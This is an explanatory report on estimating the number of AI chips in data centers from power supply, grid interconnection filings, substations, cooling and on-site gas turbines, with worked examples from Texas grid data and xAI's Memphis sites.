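# Estimating the number of AI chips in a data center from its power supply and cooling equipment

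## How a figure in megawatts becomes a number of chips

An AI data center is a group of buildings that hold the processors used to train and run AI models, and the electrical and cooling equipment those processors need. The processors are called AI chips, or accelerators. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. A large site can hold hundreds of thousands of chips, and owners seldom publish the exact number.

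The equipment around the chips is harder to keep private. Substations, generators and chillers usually stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them, and utilities and permitting offices often publish their sizes. From this information, an analyst can estimate how much electricity the site can draw, subtract the share that goes to cooling and other building services, and divide the remainder by the power needed for one chip and its supporting hardware. By this method, a 100-megawatt (MW) site filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems would hold about 38,000 chips.

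The calculation takes one line. Most of the difficulty is working out what the megawatt figure refers to, because at least five different quantities at a data center are measured in megawatts, and a figure in a news story could be any of them.

### Why power and heat track the hardware

A chip does no mechanical work. Nearly all the electricity it draws turns into heat, and the power that leaves through the data lines is negligible, as TechTarget's *How to calculate data center cooling requirements* explains. A hall whose equipment draws 80 MW therefore produces about 80 MW of heat, which the building has to remove as fast as it is produced.

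*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes how heat leaves a data center. Air or liquid passing through the racks absorbs heat, which a heat exchanger transfers to a second loop, usually of water. A chiller, in effect a very large refrigerator, cools this loop. A third loop carries the heat from the chiller to a cooling tower or other outdoor device, which releases it into the air. Some newer designs run the racks warm enough to do without the chiller for most of the year and send the hot liquid straight to outdoor fans. In either case, cooling has to run continuously, or the equipment overheats.

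The outdoor cooling equipment at an AI data center is hard to miss because the racks inside use so much power. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a single rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs uses over 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans that blow air out of the side of the building can't cool racks this dense.

Operators typically contract with utilities for the most power their facility could theoretically demand, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). Engineers size the transformers and cables to the same peak, even though average demand is much lower, so the supply cannot be much smaller than the hardware requires. Where power is scarce, operators also have a strong financial reason to use all of it. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, who built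 a 100 MW-scale AI cluster for Meta, explain in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) that unused megawatts mean missing computing capacity, which costs far more than the electricity.

Estimating the number of AI chips from a site's power supply requires other evidence that the site is an AI data center. To a utility, large steady loads look much the same whatever causes them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that some American cryptocurrency mines have capacities of up to 500 MW.

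### From the load request to the chip

The largest figure is often the **requested load**, the power a customer applies for from a utility or grid operator. **Supply capacity** is the power that the installed lines, transformers and on-site generators can deliver. The requested load can exceed supply capacity for months. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, describes such a case at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. In May 2025, the local utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150 MW, but the substation for the second 150 MW was still under construction.

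Supply capacity can also exceed what the site will ever use. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives the example of a campus that needs 150 MW at its peak. Two transformers rated at 80 megavolt-amperes (MVA) each could supply it (a transformer delivers slightly fewer megawatts than its MVA rating), but an operator may buy a third in case one fails. Adding up the ratings of all three would give 240 MVA.

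**Facility power** is the most electricity the whole site is designed to draw, including cooling, lighting and voltage conversion losses. **IT power** is the part available to servers, storage and networking. At Meta's site, Ardestani and colleagues planned for each main switchboard to supply about 3 MW, with 2.7 MW for IT equipment and 0.3 MW for mechanical systems such as cooling.

The ratio of facility power to IT power is the **peak PUE** (power usage effectiveness). Published PUE is a ratio of energies, which *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024) defines as a facility's total energy use over a year divided by that of its IT equipment. Peak PUE, a ratio of capacities, tends to be somewhat higher because cooling draws the most power on the hottest days.

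Some of the IT power feeds the switches that connect the AI servers and the machines that manage them, and the rest is the **AI server power**. **IT overhead** is total IT power divided by AI server power. Within each server, ordinary processors, memory and networking parts also use power. **Server overhead** is the power of a server divided by the combined rated power of its AI chips. A chip's rated power is its thermal design power (TDP), the maximum it can sustain, which manufacturers usually list in the specifications. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI, a research organization, puts IT overhead at 1.14 and server overhead at 1.53, which multiply to 1.74.

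Dividing by that rating gives the **chip count**. A chip from 2026 does far more than one from 2022, so analysts often convert the count to **H100-equivalents** (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's computing performance. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations and divides by the H100's rate, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second. The headline figure in Nvidia's data sheet is twice as high because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that most work cannot use.

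### The formula, with numbers

Put together, the steps from facility power to chips are:

chips = facility power / (peak PUE × chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

For example, a facility might have 100 MW of power, a peak PUE of 1.25 and 1.2 kW chips, the figure that SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives for the GB200. With the combined overhead of 1.74, each chip accounts for 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.74 = 2.61 kW of facility power. Dividing 100,000 kW by 2.61 kW gives about 38,300 chips.

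| Quantity | Value in the example | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 100 MW | peak PUE, 1.25 |
| IT power | 80 MW | IT overhead, 1.14 |
| AI server power | about 70 MW | server overhead, 1.53 |
| Power of the chips alone | about 46 MW | chip power, 1.2 kW |
| Chip count | about 38,000 | |

Less than half of the site's power reaches the chips. If each chip had 2.5 times the peak performance of an H100, the site would have roughly 95,000 H100 equivalents.

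The type of chip affects the estimate more than the PUE does. Epoch AI's default peak PUE is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, and raising it from 1.2 to 1.4 lowers the estimate from about 40,000 chips to 34,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a combined overhead of 2.03 for servers with the older H100, which is rated at 0.7 kW. At that rate, the same 100 MW would power about 56,000 chips, though their total computing performance would be lower than that of the 38,000 newer chips in the example.

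Cooling equipment enters the chain one step further down than grid paperwork does. A load request or a substation gives a figure at or above facility power, so the analyst has to divide by peak PUE. A chiller's capacity is a quantity of heat, and most of that heat comes from the IT equipment. Power supplies and lighting add a little, so the total cooling capacity falls somewhere between IT power and facility power. Epoch AI divides it by a **cooling overhead**, the ratio of heat-removal capacity to IT power, and arrives at IT power directly. If the chillers in the example could remove 88 MW and the cooling overhead were 1.1, IT power would again be 80 MW and the count again about 38,000. Peak PUE plays no part in that version, so a wrong guess about it does no harm to the chip count. (The megawatts in a chiller's rating are megawatts of heat. Its own use of electricity is much smaller, and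 adding the two together is a mistake.)

Estimates made by different methods can be checked against each other. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared figures from six sources. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others were calculated from cooling equipment or chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses the formula in reverse, calculating each machine's peak power from a known number of chips. Epoch AI trusts this method more than its cooling model, but known chip counts are harder to find.

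### Capacity, energy and actual draw

A megawatt is a unit of power, the rate of energy use. Energy is power multiplied by time, and utilities bill for it in megawatt-hours (MWh). Confusing power with energy leads to a wrong chip count even when every number is correct.

In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) calculate the power needs of a cluster of 20,480 H100s. Each chip, with its share of everything else in the racks, needs 1,389 watts, so the cluster requires 28.4 MW of IT power. They assume that the equipment draws 80% of that on average and that PUE is 1.25. The average draw from the grid is then also 28.4 MW, or 249,185 MWh a year, but only because 0.8 times 1.25 happens to equal 1. If the peak PUE is also 1.25, the site's facility power would be nearly 36 MW.

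Suppose an analyst has only the annual energy figure, converts it to an average of 28.4 MW, and uses that in the formula as if it were facility power. The result is about 16,400 chips, a fifth too few. The error would be larger for ordinary cloud computing, where Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put typical utilization at 50–60%, compared with more than 80% for AI training.

Rated power causes a similar problem for whole servers. Patel and colleagues allow 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s. Newkirk and colleagues use an average of 7.3 kW and a maximum of 8.5 kW, based on measurements during training. To find the power supply that 100,000 H100s need, they multiply 12,500 servers by 8.5 kW, which gives 106 MW. They then multiply by the PUE of a nearly worst-case hour and add a 5% margin, for a total of about 131 MW. Dividing the same 106 MW of IT power by 1,389 watts per chip would give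 only 76,000 chips. Most of the shortfall comes from the higher allowance per server, and the rest from storage, switches and other equipment that the 1,389 watts also cover.

Operators deliberately run chips below their maximum power to fit more of them into a data center. Ardestani and colleagues divide a power budget by the total power per chip, as an outside analyst would, but they don't use the chip's full rating. A GB200 chip can draw up to 1.2 kW. Lowering that limit reduces the chip's speed proportionally less than its power, so a larger number of throttled chips does more total work on the same power budget. Meta's planners chose 80% of the maximum and fitted 83,000 chips into a 150 MW data center. An estimate that assumed 1.2 kW per chip would be too low.

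### Who makes these estimates, and for what

Epoch AI publishes its results and formulas in a database, which its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched with 13 American sites. In December 2026 the organization estimated that the sites in the database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%. SemiAnalysis sells similar data to cloud companies, chipmakers and investors. It tracks more than 4,000 data centers through property records, power usage, satellite images and documents it obtains under freedom-of-information law. Academic researchers also make estimates, and journalists use satellite images too; FAS cites a *Business Insider* article of October 2025 on the growth of American data centers.

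Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to extract from satellite imagery. FAS concedes that satellites can't see GPUs through a roof but defends the imagery for broad estimates of capacity. Heim and Pilz seem right about images alone. The chip count comes from the ratios, which rest on data sheets, reference designs and some knowledge of who bought which chips.

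Energy planners can use the chain in reverse, from chips to megawatts. Patel and colleagues started from a forecast of 3 million Nvidia GPUs shipped in 2024 and calculated more than 4,200 MW of new data center demand. SemiAnalysis' *Energy Model* extends this to power plants and grids, and its intended customers include utilities. For export policy, the question is how much computing a country could host with the chips it is allowed to buy. FAS chose a data center in the United Arab Emirates as a case study partly because the US Commerce Department had agreed in November 2025 to let advanced chips be sold there. Proposals for international limits on AI, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), rely on large sites being visible from above. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)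 warns that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW and favors tracking the chips themselves.

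## What utility load requests and interconnection filings reveal

The first megawatt figure for a data center usually comes from its load request. In many regions, a large request goes to both the local utility and the grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network. More figures follow when engineers study the request, the customer and utility sign a contract, the utility switches on the supply, and a meter starts recording. The metered figure can be less than half the requested one.

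Texas has useful data on the gap between the power data centers request and the power they draw. Its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), has compared the two, and it publishes totals for the stages between request and use.

### From application to meter

For a site of 75 MW or more, the customer gives its utility a load information form, signed attestations and a computer model of the site's electrical behavior, and the utility forwards them to ERCOT. The customer requests the maximum power it wants to be able to draw and usually includes a ramp schedule showing how much of that power the site will need each year. A customer requesting 500 MW might need 100 MW in the first year and the full 500 MW only in the fourth.

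ERCOT then studies how much of the load the grid can serve. It used to study projects one at a time, but under a process called Batch Zero, which Texas regulators approved in June 2026, it studies many together. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) explains that many projects with finished studies keep the capacity set in those studies. ERCOT still has to decide how much capacity to allocate to the others, and this can be less than they requested.

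An interconnection agreement turns the allocation into contracted demand, the amount the utility commits to deliver. The site can start drawing power once ERCOT approves it to energize. The metered peak, which is the highest demand the site has reached, exists only after that.

ERCOT (2026) counted 445.8 gigawatts (GW) of large-load applications in its monthly report for April. The table combines the totals from that report with the definitions in ERCOT's operational overview for June 2026.

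| Stage in the queue | What the megawatts mean | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | Requested load that ERCOT cannot yet review | 321 GW |
| Under ERCOT review | Requested load with studies in progress | 93.7 GW |
| Planning requirements met | Load that has cleared the studies | 22 GW |
| Approved to energize, not operational | Permitted load that ERCOT has not seen in use | 3.2 GW |
| Observed energized | Sum of the highest demand each site has ever reached | 5.9 GW |

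Almost three quarters of the queue is in the first row. A project can appear in two rows because ERCOT moves any megawatts that fail a study back to "no studies submitted" and leaves the rest where they are.

None of these totals identifies a site. ERCOT breaks the queue down by project size, utility and date, but its *February TAC Report* (2026) merges categories with fewer than five customers to protect their data. Even insiders struggle to match requests to projects. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues from the consultancy DNV and ERCOT, draws on a confidential log of 244 requests. Most of the large projects with start dates from 2027 onward had no information that would let the team check them.

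An outside analyst therefore usually gets a named site's figure from other sources. Utilities sometimes announce it, as Memphis's utility did for xAI. It may also appear in state regulators' dockets when a utility seeks approval for a special contract or a new power plant, though utilities often black out the number. Epoch AI has also used a list of new loads from MISO (the grid operator for much of the Midwest), a tax abatement agreement for Crusoe's Goodnight data center in Texas, and a Crusoe impact report that gave the Abilene site's power capacity.

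These sources rarely specify which stage a figure comes from. When a local newspaper describes a "500 MW data center", the developer may have requested 500 MW, signed a contract for it, or received a permit for 500 MW of generators. The figure's date helps narrow down the possibilities. A figure from before construction is almost certainly a request or a plan, and a figure from a site that has been running for only a month and is still installing servers can't be a metered peak.

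### Why the meter shows less than the request

Developers often request power at several locations for a data center they intend to build only once. These duplicate applications greatly inflate the queue, but they matter less when estimating the chip count at a known site. Once the building is up, it is clear which application was real, and the remaining uncertainty is how much of the requested power the site will use.

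Load requests can exceed what gets built, partly because they include later phases. A developer who hopes to put up eight buildings has good reason to request power for all eight at the start, since a second application could take years, but the later buildings may never be built. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a March 2026 report that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand their Abilene site. Epoch AI gives the example of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, where construction of the second phase paused in January 2025.

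Electricity demand can rise slowly even after a building is finished. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the time between a site's first use of electricity and the start of computing. At the six AI sites in their sample, the median was zero days, but the 75th percentile was 686 days. Among 28 cloud data centers, the slowest tenth took more than 1,042 days. After computing started, demand typically kept rising for another year or two.

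Engineers also add a safety margin, but a margin like the 5% that Newkirk and colleagues added is too small to explain why a site draws half the power it requested. Unfinished phases, equipment not yet installed, and servers rarely all running at full power at once must account for most of the gap.

Load requests can also understate facility power, because a site with its own generators may ask the grid only for the power they can't supply. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the research group Better Data Center Project, traces the power supply of the data centers that Anthropic has contracted to use and finds that about a quarter of the power, or 2.5 GW, comes from on-site gas generators. The group has also counted 177 GW of planned on-site gas capacity across the industry. A site with no grid connection may never file a request at all. According to the American Public Power Association, such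 sites generally fall outside ERCOT's interconnection process, although they may still have to register with the state.

A data center next to an existing power plant may connect on the plant's side of the meter, an arrangement that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) calls co-located load. The site's demand then appears on the grid partly as a drop in the plant's output, so an analyst who looks only for new deliveries to a customer could miss it.

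### The discounts that planners apply

Grid planners have to decide how much of the requested load to build for. ERCOT's *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) reported in April 2025 that data centers due to enter service between 2022 and 2024 had drawn 49.8% of the load they requested. New large loads of all kinds had started about 220 days late on average.

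Projects without a contract were given a separate discount. Since January 2025, Texas rules had allowed a utility to include such a project in its forecast if one of its officers signed a letter vouching for the load. Between the 2024 and 2025 forecasts, the data center growth that utilities expected by 2030 rose from 29.6 GW to 78 GW, and most of the increase came from projects backed by officers' letters. Of the load from projects of this type due in 2024, only 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

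ERCOT multiplies the two ratios. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025) gives the example of a 100 MW data center backed only by an officer's letter, which counts as 100 × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW. If the same data center had a signed contract, ERCOT's transmission planners would count all 100 MW.

These ratios depend on the purpose of the forecast, so anyone who borrows one should check what it was for. The April forecast cut contracted data centers to 49.8% as well, but transmission planners counted them at 100% again, presumably because building a line too small is worse than building it too large. ERCOT faced the opposite risk in its own budget, since a fee on electricity use pays for its operations and an optimistic forecast would leave it short of money. For the budget, it counted officer-letter projects at only 20% and assumed that every new load would arrive a year late.

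The 55.4% figure is poorly suited to assessing a single site. It measures the share of projects that had arrived by a certain date, and an analyst who can see a data center in a satellite image already knows that it arrived. Some of the missing projects were also only late. A project due in December 2024 that ran 220 days behind would have counted as a failure in February 2025. The 49.8% figure is more useful because it compares load with the amount requested, but it includes sites that had been open for only a few months.

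Rosenberg and colleagues had better data, meter readings from 54 Texas data centers through August 2025. They divided each site's demand by the connection capacity that ERCOT or the utility had authorized. On average, a site's highest demand to date rose during the first year or two and then leveled off at 40% to 50% of that capacity. The typical daily peak was much lower, at about 20% for nearly three years and 30% after five and a half.

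That agrees well with ERCOT's 49.8%, but neither figure is specific to AI data centers. Of the 54 sites, 28 were cloud data centers, 13 were cryptocurrency mines, seven rented space to other companies and only six were AI facilities. The chart with the 40–50% plateau covers sites that had operated for at least four and a half years, so they must have opened by early 2021, before the current generation of AI data centers. The ratio for a large AI site is probably higher, because AI training keeps equipment busier than ordinary cloud work, but six sites are too few to establish how much higher.

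The share of approved load in use also depends on which peak is counted. ERCOT had approved 8,926 MW of large loads to energize by June 2026, and their individual peaks during that month added up to 3,966 MW, or 44%. The April totals use the highest demand each site has ever reached, which gives 5.9 GW of about 9.1 GW, or 65%. The record peak is the better guide to installed hardware, because a site that once drew 200 MW must have had equipment capable of drawing it. Both percentages cover all large loads, including cryptocurrency mines.

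Planners outside Texas have also cut their forecasts. The utility AEP halved its forecast of data center demand, according to a February 2026 *Utility Dive* article that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, and a manufacturers' group argued that the new number was still too high. Removing whole projects can produce such a cut, so it does not imply that each remaining project will draw half the power it requested, and it cannot be used the way ERCOT's 49.8% can.

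### A 500 MW request, worked through

Suppose a data center in Texas requested 500 MW, and nothing else about its size is public. Depending on the ratio, the 500 MW becomes:

| Ratio | Source | Result | What the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Haesler, for signed contracts | 500 MW | Load the grid must be ready to serve |
| 65% | ERCOT, April 2026 totals | 325 MW | Record peak, average of all large loads |
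| 49.8% | Vegas and colleagues | 249 MW | Observed load, data centers due 2022–2024 |
| 40–50% | Rosenberg and colleagues | 200–250 MW | Highest demand after two years |
| 27.6% | Haesler, for officers' letters | 138 MW | Average over projects that may never open |

The last row is an average across projects, not a plausible size for any one site. If half of all 500 MW projects fail and the others draw 250 MW each, the average is 125 MW, even though every project draws either 250 MW or nothing.

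The middle rows estimate a site's metered peak, which is a lower bound on its facility power because a site can't draw more than its design capacity for long. Applying ERCOT's 49.8% to the 500 MW request gives a lower end of about 250 MW. The upper end is the full 500 MW, which would be right if the developer finished every phase and requested only what the design needs.

At the earlier example's 2.61 kW of facility power per GB200 chip, 249 MW would supply about 95,000 chips and 500 MW about 192,000. The request alone therefore leaves the chip count uncertain by a factor of two, even if the chip type is known. If all of an AI site's buildings are finished, the upper half of the range seems more likely. If only half of the planned buildings are finished, counting buildings would give a better estimate than applying a statewide average.

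Discounting also risks counting the same gap twice. The 49.8% is low partly because some of the data centers behind it were not yet full. An analyst who starts from 249 MW and then subtracts empty halls would therefore deduct some unused capacity twice. It is safer to keep separate figures for what the site could hold and what it holds now.

Rosenberg and colleagues face a version of this problem when they measure demand as a share of the authorized connection, then multiply that share by the installed capacity listed in a commercial database. Their result is correct only if the two capacities are about equal. That may be a fair assumption for Texas as a whole, where errors at different sites can cancel out. But an analyst studying a single site is trying to find the difference between the authorized connection and the installed capacity, so they can't assume the two are about equal.

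On-site generation can raise the top of the range above the requested 500 MW. If the request covers only grid power and a gas plant supplies a quarter of the total, facility power could be 500 / 0.75, or about 667 MW.

### What the new rules disclose

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 to make large connections more transparent and to protect other customers from paying for them. The law requires an applicant to tell its utility about any similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. These disclosures should help utilities identify duplicate requests, but they aren't public.

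A Texas forecasting rule that took effect on March 1, 2026 changes which large loads the official load forecast counts. According to ERCOT, after 2026 the forecast will count a large load only if the customer has signed an interconnection agreement that meets the state's requirements. A letter from one of the customer's officers will no longer be enough, so the forecast should reflect contracted demand more and requested demand less.

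The last forecast before that change shows why Texas wanted it. In April 2026, ERCOT projected demand of 367,790 MW by 2032, more than four times the state's record of 85,508 MW. Texas Scorecard reported that one utility, Oncor, submitted large loads reaching 109,554 MW by 2032, which alone exceeds that record. ERCOT told regulators it had concerns about using the numbers.

In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered two ways to correct them. The first was to update the 2025 approach, based on how many data centers and similar loads had energized by March 2026 as promised. The second was to count only the projects classed as mature in Batch Zero. Regulators chose the second in June. ERCOT expected roughly 100 GW of the 450 GW requested to qualify for the batch, either as mature projects or as candidates for further study. The decision makes sense for planning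 power lines, but the first option would have provided a new ratio of promised to actual load, which would have been more useful for estimating a single site.

On August 3, 2026, with requests at an estimated 474 GW, Governor Greg Abbott stalled Batch Zero by ordering ERCOT to verify every data center in the queue before letting any proceed. ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) announced that the operator would hold back the classifications due four days later. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reported that projects must disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community or risk losing access to the grid. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reported that the pause could also affect the long-term forecast. Ownership would be the most useful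 disclosure for estimating chip counts, since the owner's identity is often the best clue to the type of chip, but only if ERCOT publishes it by site.

At the federal level, FERC opened a proceeding on large loads after the Department of Energy proposed reforms in October 2025. In June 2026, FERC ordered regional grid operators, including PJM, which serves Northern Virginia and most of Ohio, to justify or change their procedures. The law firm Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) notes that the orders give guidance but impose no single national tariff. What an outsider can learn about a site will therefore still depend on the region.

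In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began asking operators directly, through pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia–Washington, DC area (EIA 2026). The questions cover electricity consumption, energy sources, site characteristics and servers. Participation is voluntary, and each company has to report on only one data center. EIA plans to follow the pilots with a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Site-level answers on both servers and power would let analysts test the whole chain of inference, but annual consumption alone would have the problems with energy figures described earlier.

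### Europe, China and the Gulf

A 2024 European Union regulation requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report that power every year to a European database. American analysts have to infer this figure. An analyst who had it would need neither the load request nor the PUE. However, the regulation keeps individual reports confidential, and the public sees only totals for countries and for the EU as a whole.

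Analysts have much less paperwork for China and the Gulf states. Epoch AI notes that the publication of permits varies between local governments even within the United States, and varies more between countries. Without these documents, it has little information about buildings where construction has not started.

Company announcements partly fill the gap, but they tend to lead with the largest number. When OpenAI and its partners announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the headline figure was 5 GW for the whole campus. OpenAI's part was 1 GW, and the first phase, due in 2026, was 200 MW. Using the campus figure to estimate the number of chips in the first phase would give a count 25 times too high. To find out how much of a planned campus has been built, an analyst has to look at the electrical equipment at the site.

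## Reading capacity from substations, turbines and backup generators

A large data center can have three kinds of electrical equipment outside: substations that bring in power from the grid, gas turbines that generate power on site, and backup generators that take over during an outage. Manufacturers rate all of it in megawatts or a similar unit, but adding up the ratings would usually give far too high a total, because much of this equipment exists to replace other equipment that fails. An analyst has to count the units, find out how much power each can deliver, and work out which of them supply the site at the same time.

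### What a substation looks like from above

A substation lowers the voltage of grid transmission lines to a level the site can distribute to its buildings. FAS describes a typical American substation as an open, flat lot of gray concrete covered in thin metalwork. Steel frames called gantries hold up the equipment, and metal strips called busbars carry current across the lot. The transformers, which change the voltage, look like boxes. The metalwork casts visible shadows unless the sun is directly overhead. A switchyard looks much the same but normally has no transformers, because it only routes power between lines at the same voltage.

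According to FAS, identifying these features requires a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, so a large transformer would fill about one pixel. Google Earth's free images are much sharper but often months old. A recent commercial image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

The incoming line sets a rough upper limit on the power supply. A three-phase line carries √3 × voltage × current × power factor, and the conductors overheat if the current rises too far. Higher voltages need taller towers and longer insulators, so an analyst can often judge the voltage from photographs. In November 2026, Elon Musk posted that xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, was getting a 500-kilovolt (kV) connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power company, for almost 1 GW of additional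 power. At 500 kV, 1,000 MVA takes about 1,150 amperes in each phase. At 161 kV, the voltage of a line that the local utility had to improve for Colossus 1, it would take about 3,600 amperes, which is more than a single line of that type normally carries. The voltage therefore makes Musk's figure plausible but doesn't confirm it. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA has not given a capacity in megawatts, a date or a line for the connection.

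### From transformer ratings to megawatts

Current heats a transformer's windings whether or not it does useful work, so manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which depend only on voltage and current. The power factor is the share of the MVA that does useful work. It is usually 0.95 or higher at a data center, because modern server power supplies keep it close to 1. Using 0.95 when the true value is 0.98 lowers the estimate by only 3%.

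A large transformer can have several ratings, because the power it can handle depends on how fast it sheds heat. A nameplate might read 60/80/100 MVA. The first number applies when the oil inside cools by natural circulation, the second when one set of fans is running, and the third when a second set of fans or an oil pump is running too. Planning documents may quote any of the three.

Most large substations also have a spare transformer, like the third 80 MVA transformer in the earlier example. A substation's firm capacity is the power it can still deliver with its largest transformer out of service. For three 100 MVA transformers, firm capacity is 200 MVA, or 190 MW at a power factor of 0.95. The table shows how the chip count changes when an analyst gets one of these steps wrong, using the earlier example's 2.61 kW of facility power per GB200 chip.

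| Reading of three 60/80/100 MVA transformers | Power | GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| All three at the top rating, with MVA taken as MW | 300 MW | 115,000 |
| Two at the top rating, power factor 0.95 | 190 MW | 73,000 |
| Two at the lowest rating, power factor 0.95 | 114 MW | 44,000 |

Counting a spare transformer as usable capacity causes a larger error than any plausible mistake in the power factor. But not every operator has a spare. A company that wants its chips running as early as possible might accept the risk of going without one and load all three transformers, which would bring the true figure close to 285 MW. A photograph can't show whether one transformer is a spare, though a contract or a utility's study might.

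Transformer nameplates are also illegible in satellite images, so an analyst without planning documents has to compare the transformers with others of known rating. Size is a weak guide to rating because, for transformers of similar design, the rating grows with roughly the fourth power of their length. Doubling the rating makes a transformer only about 19% longer. On a 9-meter transformer that is 1.7 meters, or three to four pixels in an image with 50-centimeter resolution.

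At very high voltages, utilities often build one transformer as three separate tanks, one for each phase, so an analyst who counts each tank as a transformer would estimate three times the true capacity. Power may also pass through two sets of transformers in a row, for example from 500 kV to 161 kV and then from 161 kV to the site's own distribution voltage. Only one set should count toward capacity, because the same electricity flows through both.

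### Neighbors, later phases and roofs

A substation beside a data center may serve someone else. For example, *2025 xAI Update* (2025), by Memphis's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), mentions "a very large TVA/MLGW substation just west of the facility" at Colossus 2. But in July 2025, MLGW (2025) said that it was supplying around 0.5 MW to the address and was not powering the supercomputer. Following the power lines helps show which site a substation serves, unless they run underground.

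Owners also build substations for later phases. A campus with one finished building may already have transformers for four, in which case the buildings are a better guide to current capacity than the substation, which reflects the plan. A substation can also have fewer transformers than planned, and a gravel pad or an empty bay between two transformers often marks the place for a third.

Some increases in capacity leave almost nothing to see. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory, and the substation that had served the factory could at first supply 8 MW. According to MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, the utility planned to raise this to 50 MW by adding several circuit breakers. DatacenterDynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee* put the cost at $760,000, against $24 million for a new 150 MW substation. An analyst comparing images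 from before and after such an upgrade could easily miss a sixfold increase. (In 2025 the old substation was still supplying 8 MW.)

In China and the Gulf, a roof often hides a substation's transformers from satellites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Chinese substations often stand inside a rectangular building with cables coming out of it. FAS also found indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, where heat is one reason to enclose them. Other reasons are to reduce noise or to house compact gas-insulated switchgear. The cables still identify the building, and images from the construction period may show the transformers if a satellite passed before the roof went on. Otherwise the analyst depends on the company's figures. Khazna, for example, announced 100 MW for its data center in Ajman, in 20 halls of 5 MW each. The local utility's power station near the site is a white-roofed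 block, so it can't be used to check that figure.

### The third substation at Colossus 1

Comparing a substation with one of known capacity worked well at Colossus 1. In July 2024, MLGW published a Google Earth image that marked the old 8 MW substation, northeast of the building, and the site of a future 150 MW substation to the northwest. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation to the southeast, about as large as the northwestern one, so FAS inferred that it could also deliver about 150 MW.

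MLGW's update supports this. Of the 150 MW xAI was receiving by then, 142 MW came through the new northwestern substation and 8 MW through the old one. The capacities of these two substations and the one still under construction for xAI's second 150 MW add up to 308 MW, slightly more than the 300 MW xAI had requested. The estimate from the site's cooling equipment was about 200 to 500 MW.

The close match is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. MLGW had announced the purpose of the third substation in May 2025, five months before the satellite took the image, so the estimate was not a blind prediction. The conditions were also unusually favorable, because the same utility was connecting the same customer in two equal steps and had published the size of the first. Two substations of equal area built for different customers could differ much more in capacity. MLGW's figures also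 describe the power it agreed to deliver, which may be less than the transformers could carry.

Even that service is not always available, because xAI agreed to reduce its use of grid power when demand in the region is high. Colossus 1 has another source of power, which it needs at those times to keep all its chips running.

### Counting gas turbines

Behind-the-meter generation is power from a plant that supplies a site directly, without passing through the utility's meter. For data centers, it comes mostly from gas turbines, which companies can get faster than a large grid connection and can rent on trailers. The Better Data Center Project found that 80% of the on-site capacity for Anthropic's contracted data centers consists of engines and simple-cycle turbines, which burn gas and let the hot exhaust escape. An outside analyst can count these units because each has its own exhaust stack.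 In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust also makes steam for another turbine, which typically supplies about a third of the output, so counting only the gas turbines would underestimate the plant's capacity.

From above, a turbine's exhaust stack looks like a circle. FAS also identified square gray air filters at Colossus 1 and curved structures beside them that resemble mushroom caps. The turbines stand in neat rows, facing the same way, and are larger than diesel generators. Once the analyst has a count and a model, the calculation is:

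dependable output = (number of turbines − spares) × output of one turbine in local conditions

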